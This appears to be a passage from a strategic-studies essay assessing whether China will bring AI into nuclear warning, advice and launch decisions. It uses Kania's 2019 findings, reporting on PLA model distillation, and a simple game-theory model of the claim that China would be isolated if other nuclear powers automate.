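A program that recognises missiles is much more realistic than one that predicts an enemy's intentions. Engineers can record the heat of a rocket launch, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Preparations for a first strike might also look the same as preparations to retaliate against one.

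Kania warned that scarce data could make false positives more likely. China's inexperience adds to this problem. Its warning satellites are new, and Kania thought it had less practice with false alarms than the United States or Russia.

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and the PLA has found ways to work with less computing power. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers widely use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs so that the small model can run on modest hardware. Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that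 it could run entirely inside military networks.

Other researchers shrank an image-processing program so that drones could navigate and help choose targets after losing communications. None of the examples in the review is a nuclear system, but they show that the PLA can build useful specialised software without the computing power needed to train a leading model. Anthropic, an American AI company, warned that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original.

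Chip shortages matter least for automated launch, the most dangerous use of autonomy. The Soviet Perimeter system ran on 1980s electronics, and a rule such as "launch if there are explosions and no contact with Beijing" needs almost no computing power. Chips matter more for large models that search huge amounts of intelligence or advise commanders. Export controls might therefore slow China's work on analysis and advice, but they can't prevent it from automating a launch.

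### Kania's assessment seven years later

In 2019 Kania found no "unambiguous evidence" that the PLA had brought AI into its nuclear command system or would do so soon, though she would not have been surprised to see AI take on a larger role. She thought China might be more open to new technology than other nuclear powers because it had less old equipment and wanted to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. She read Chinese textbooks, official commentaries and technical papers, so she was judging the PLA's interests more than its hardware.

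Later events support most of her reasoning. China has built the warning satellites she expected it to want and practised the rapid launches that would make them useful. It has kept its no-first-use pledge, as she predicted, and there is still no sign that it has delegated launch authority. Its military research on AI has expanded greatly, but published examples still mostly concern conventional war.

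Her main finding, a lack of evidence for AI in China's warning network, has also held, but it is harder to interpret now. In 2019 China had at most an experimental satellite warning system, so there may have been little to automate. China now has a much larger network and more capable software, but outsiders still can't see how it uses either, so the lack of evidence doesn't show whether the PLA has adopted AI.

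It is still unclear whether AI would make false alarms more or less common in China. China has not published the error rates of its sensors.

### Warning, advice, launch and delivery vehicles

China is very likely to automate more of its *warning* and data handling. The vulnerability of its forces, time pressure and the volume of sensor data all favour doing so, and it doesn't threaten Xi's authority. The arguments against it are mostly about accuracy, and the PLA may see inaccuracy as a reason to improve the software. The risk of a mistaken launch is greatest if China combines a sensitive detector with a plan to launch before radar confirmation.

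China is also likely to use machines for advice, but probably at first in conventional planning, intelligence analysis and the preparation of nuclear options, well before Xi receives a machine's recommendation. Keeping the final decision with a person would not make such advice safe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American operators of Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the authority to hold fire, but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Chinese officers who fear punishment might be even less willing to overrule a machine that their superiors had approved.

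Automated *launch* is unlikely on present evidence, and a system that launches on warning is the least likely form. It would carry the greatest risk from false alarms and take away Xi's personal control, and a larger arsenal makes it less necessary. A system that retaliates only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership is more plausible. It would fit China's no-first-use pledge, its refusal to delegate launch authority and its fear of a surprise attack, and China could build one with old technology. The main obstacle is political, because Xi would have to trust the people who built it and accept that it might act without him. He might become willing to do so if he came to doubt that any successor could give the order to retaliate.

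*Delivery vehicles* will probably become more autonomous in flight. Kania expected the extreme speed of hypersonic weapons to encourage this, since there may be no time to consult a human when a vehicle must evade defences. China is much less likely to use uncrewed craft to carry nuclear weapons on patrol. Horowitz and colleagues note that drones had already flown for 80 hours, twice as long as the longest missions by B-2 bomber crews, which could make them harder to destroy on the ground. But a drone can crash or be captured, as an American stealth drone was in Iran in 2011. China stores most of its warheads in a central depot, so it is unlikely to send them out for days with nobody on board.

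An underwater weapon like Poseidon would better address China's worries about American missile defences, because China would not have to release it until after an attack. At Poseidon's reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than three days to cross the roughly 5,500 nautical miles from the Chinese coast to California. That is too slow for a quick response, but China could still use the weapon to threaten retaliation. If China could not recall it, the weapon might arrive after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting.

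## Would China be left isolated if other nuclear powers automate?

A government that knows the dangers of automation might still automate for fear of being left behind. In China's case, the argument is that it will be isolated if other nuclear powers automate more of their command systems and it does not. No author seems to have made this argument in full, so this version is pieced together from remarks that mostly date from 2018 and 2019. "Isolated" could mean that China's command system is slower, that its threats are less believable, or that it stands apart diplomatically.

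### Where the claim comes from

The closest published wording is from Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays based on a September 2018 workshop in Beijing. She wrote that some East Asian states expected a division into AI "haves" and "have-nots" and had decided not to fall behind. But she was describing AI in general, and the states included Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons.

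Chinese participants were more specific. One called automated nuclear response a "fact, rather than a guess", arguing that Russia and the United States were no longer merely considering launch on warning. Another remark was that American AI might turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that China might suffer several attacks in a row without a chance to retaliate. China would then have to take countermeasures in advance. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to the collection, made a related argument about cyberspace, writing that stability suffers if one power dominates AI, whereas two rivals of similar strength can deter each other.

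Saalman also told Gady in 2018 that China could be expected to "follow suit" when the United States or Russia announced a new system, as it had with hypersonic glide vehicles. In 2023, Saltini warned that fear of falling behind might push the five recognised nuclear powers into a race to adopt AI before anyone had shown it to be reliable.

These authors describe a fear of falling behind or a habit of copying rivals, and none of them concludes that China would be isolated. Horowitz and colleagues argue instead that a state accepts the risk of automation because it doubts its own ability to retaliate. A rival's weapons can cause that doubt even if the rival has not automated its own launch decisions. Horowitz and colleagues trace China's fear of a disarming attack partly to American advances in fast strike weapons.

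### A slower command system

The military version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other nuclear powers will automate their command systems and act faster.
2. A state that acts more slowly than its rivals is more likely to lose its weapons before it can use them.
3. China will not automate.
4. China will therefore be more exposed to a disarming attack than other nuclear powers are.

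Other powers are automating warning and advice, but there is no evidence that any of them leaves the launch decision to a machine in normal operation. Saltini found that all five recognised nuclear powers want AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions, and that all five stress human oversight. The workshop participant's "fact" blurs the distinction between automated warning and automated launch, because a person can still give the order under launch on warning. China is very likely to automate its warning system too, so it would be isolated only if the others went on to automate launch.

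Faster launch decisions in other countries would also not necessarily shorten China's time to respond, which starts when an enemy missile leaves the ground. If software let an American president approve an attack in two minutes instead of 15, a land-based missile would still take about half an hour to arrive, and China's leaders would have as long to respond as before.

A rival's speed matters more for mobile launchers. Suppose a Chinese launcher parks at one site for 40 minutes and a satellite spots it on arrival. An American missile would take 30 minutes to reach the site and could not change its aim in flight. If the Americans need 15 minutes to analyse the image and approve a strike, the missile lands five minutes after the launcher has left. If they need only two minutes, it lands eight minutes before the launcher is due to leave. China has remedies that don't require a computer that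 can order a launch. It could solve the problem by moving the launcher every half hour, and faster warning would also help because the crew could drive away.

The value of speed depends on whether China's forces can survive a first strike. According to Cunningham, China's command system has prioritized strict control and the ability to ride out a nuclear attack since 1967. A state that plans to ride out an attack needs communications that still work afterward, but it can retaliate an hour later if necessary.

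China has some reason to doubt that this plan is still enough. In a paper for Brookings, Talmadge (2019) explains that the United States strongly resists accepting mutual vulnerability with China and has instead sought weapons and defences that could limit the damage China would do in a nuclear war. In January 2025 Donald Trump announced a large expansion of American missile defences, the "Golden Dome". If China launched before an attack landed, it would have more missiles to overwhelm those defences. It could get the same result by building more missiles, as it is already doing.

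A lag would also take time to become dangerous. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries benefit from new technology only after they have worked it into their training, doctrine and routines, which is slow. If China noticed a rival's lead, it would probably have years to respond.

### Less believable threats

The version about credibility goes like this:

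1. An enemy is more likely to believe a nuclear threat if a machine will carry it out.
2. Other nuclear powers will make automated threats, and China will not.
3. Enemies can tell which states have automated.
4. China's threats will therefore be less believable than those of other nuclear powers.

The British experiments partly supported the first premise, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) again suggests that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The second premise describes a possible future. North Korea has a law promising automatic retaliation, but no nuclear power is known to have built an automated system and announced it as a threat.

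Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would matter less than it seems to, because one nuclear power's threats can become more believable without making another's less so. American leaders judge whether China would retaliate by looking at China's forces and leaders, and a new automated system in Russia wouldn't change their answer.

A direct confrontation is different, because it resembles the game of chicken. If the United States automated its threats in a crisis over Taiwan, and China knew it, China would have a stronger reason to back down. China could not remove that disadvantage by automating afterwards, because then neither side could back down. Chicken favours whoever commits first, so it gives China a reason to automate before its rivals but no reason to follow them.

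The commitment must also be visible. Automation depends on software, which Horowitz and colleagues say is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. They compare a state in this position to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer swerve.

### Standing apart diplomatically

China could stand apart diplomatically by refusing a rule that other nuclear powers accept or by keeping one that they abandon.

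In the argument about refusing a rule, most nuclear powers agree not to automate launch, and other governments penalise China for not joining them. This isolation would come from other states' restraint, so it gives China a reason not to automate.

So far, staying outside such agreements seems to have done China little harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published by the Texas National Security Review, reports that sixty countries support an American-sponsored declaration on responsible military AI. China is not among them, but India has shunned the declaration too (SIPRI 2026). The United States declined to sign the text of the 2026 summit in Spain. China can also discuss the subject elsewhere. At workshops for the SIPRI project that produced Saalman's collection, Chinese participants proposed the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation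 Organisation, though Americans doubted that either could get beyond bloc politics.

A 2022 Chinese position paper on AI ethics opposed "building of exclusive groups" and the obstruction of other countries' technological development. Su and Yuan read this as concern that other countries will cut their technological and strategic ties with China. Losing those ties could hurt China badly, but whether China automates its nuclear command would have little effect on that risk.

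China's history is evidence against the argument that it would suffer by keeping a shared limit on automation after the other nuclear powers dropped it. According to RAND (2017), its small arsenal and restrained posture had in many ways made it "an outlier in the nuclear world". China has held to no first use since 1964 without persuading the United States or Russia to do the same. If China is now giving up some of its restraint, it is because it fears for its missiles, and there is little sign that it was embarrassed to be different.

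Governments also don't have much of a rule to abandon yet. Perry World House observes that they have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

### A game with two choices

A simple game shows when a rival's automation would give China a reason to automate too. China and a rival each choose to *automate* launch or *hold back*. Holding back means using software for warning and advice but leaving the launch decision to a person. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). China's ranking comes first in each cell.

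If both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, the rankings might look like this:

| Survivable Chinese force | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **China automates** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

China and its rival both prefer that neither automates, because either side's machine could start a war by mistake. If only one side is going to have a machine, each would rather own it and be able to switch it off. Both consider two machines the worst outcome. If China scores the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), holding back gets it 4 instead of 3 when its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 when its rival automates. China therefore does better by holding back whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival.

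Now suppose China's force is vulnerable, and its leaders believe that an automated rival could disarm them:

| Vulnerable Chinese force | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **China automates** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

The most defensible form of the isolation claim changes only two numbers. Being the only side without automation is now China's worst outcome, so China should automate only if its rival does.

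The rival in this table has a secure force and does better by holding back. If China knows that, both will hold back. The danger is greater if the rival also feels vulnerable and ranks the outcomes as China does. Two outcomes are then stable, one where both hold back and get 4 each, and one where both automate and get 2 each. Once both have automated, neither gains by stopping alone. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence, so a rival that feels insecure is quite possible.

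A more desperate China might prefer being the only side to automate over mutual restraint, which would swap the 4 and the 3 in its left-hand column. It would then automate regardless of what its rival did, so fear of isolation would not affect its decision. The isolation claim therefore applies only to a China that is insecure enough to fear a rival's automation but not so insecure that it would automate anyway.

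China would also have to guess what its rival had done. Let *q* be the probability that the rival has automated, *a* the harm to China of automating when the rival has not, and *b* the harm of holding back when the rival has. For the vulnerable force in the table, holding back is better if

(1 − *q*) × *a* > *q* × *b*, which is the same as *q* < *a* / (*a* + *b*).

China's choice depends on a probability threshold, as does the decision to respond to a missile alarm. If lacking automation when its rival has it is nine times as bad as automating unnecessarily, China should hold back only while it thinks the chance that its rival has automated is below 10 per cent. The rankings alone don't show how much worse one harm is than the other.

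The result depends most on the assumption that a rival's automated launch system would endanger China's missiles, which is mostly wrong. An American system that automatically retaliated after an attack on the United States would not help find Chinese launchers. Software that searches satellite images for launchers is a much greater threat to them, and the United States could use it while people made every launch decision. If Chinese planners distinguished between these two kinds of automation, they would have much less reason to rank being the only side without automated launch as the worst outcome.

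The game also leaves out China's other options. China can build more missiles, move its launchers more often, or improve its warning and communications. Any of these could make its force less vulnerable and move it from the second table towards the first.

Finally, both sides in the game choose once, at the same time, but in practice China can wait to see what its rivals do. Holding back now is less risky because a basic system for retaliating after nuclear explosions needs only old technology, so China could probably build one fairly quickly if a rival's behaviour changed.

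### What restraint could win and automation could cost

Holding back from automation might even improve China's diplomatic position. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear weapons might offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues, and is looking for proposals that Beijing, as a leader in AI alongside the United States, could accept. A Chinese initiative would have an audience. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the subject has already reached the United Nations, several US–China summits and the US Congress.

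China could offer to extend the Lima promise from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the launch itself. If China has no plan to automate launch, it would give up very little by doing this. If the United States refused, the United States would be isolated rather than China.

Such an offer might particularly appeal to China's neighbours. In Saalman's collection, the Japanese contributor Nishida Michiru suggests that nuclear-armed states ban AI-enabled nuclear forces or at least adopt a principle of meaningful human control, perhaps in a non-binding agreement. Arie Koichi, also from Japan, warns that AI in nuclear forces could undermine the American nuclear protection that Japan and South Korea rely on, and wants both countries consulted. If China automated its launch system, both would have a reason to seek closer military cooperation with Washington.

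Automation could also leave China more exposed to attack. An enemy that believed a Chinese automated system might launch by mistake would have a strong incentive to disable it, through a cyberattack or a strike on its sensors. In a crisis, that enemy might also put its own forces on higher alert. China would then need even faster warning, which would worsen the problem automation was supposed to solve.

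China could gain only so much from restraint. Talmadge judged in 2019 that China's nuclear modernisation did not appear to signal a more ambitious doctrine, but that it was causing anxiety in Washington anyway. Saalman found that the United States was planning its nuclear forces around Chinese and Russian technological advances, not just their stated doctrines. A promise to limit automation would probably carry more weight with governments that already wanted an agreement with China than with the Pentagon. It would also do little to offset the effect of 320 new missile silos, which are visible in satellite images.

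### When nobody can see the machine

If China held back from automating, secrecy would prevent other governments from confirming it, and they might give China no credit. Its rivals would also have nothing definite to be alarmed about if it automated in secret. Formal inspections would not settle whether China had automated, because software is so easy to change. Nishida thinks regular visits might still build some confidence over time, since they don't have to meet the same standard of proof.

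But secrets about nuclear command do not always last. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter hidden, but Blair described it publicly in 1993. If outsiders discovered a Chinese system, China would face the alarm it had hoped to avoid and would have broken the spirit of the Lima statement, if not its wording.

Secrecy also removes much of the reason for copying a rival. If other states don't know that China has an automated system, the system cannot make China's threats more believable or get China counted among the states that have automated. It could still reassure China's own leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths, but that benefit would not depend on whether other nuclear powers had automated.

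Secrecy does not remove suspicion. In the second table, China's choice depends on what it believes its rival has done, and it may be wrong. The workshop participant who called automated nuclear response a fact was speaking in 2018, when the United States had no such system. If senior Chinese officers believe the same thing, China could automate to avoid being left behind by a rival that had never automated. Nishida mentions a proposal called "radical transparency" that might reduce this risk. A state would show its adversaries the algorithm that advises it on escalation, though this could also help them deceive it.
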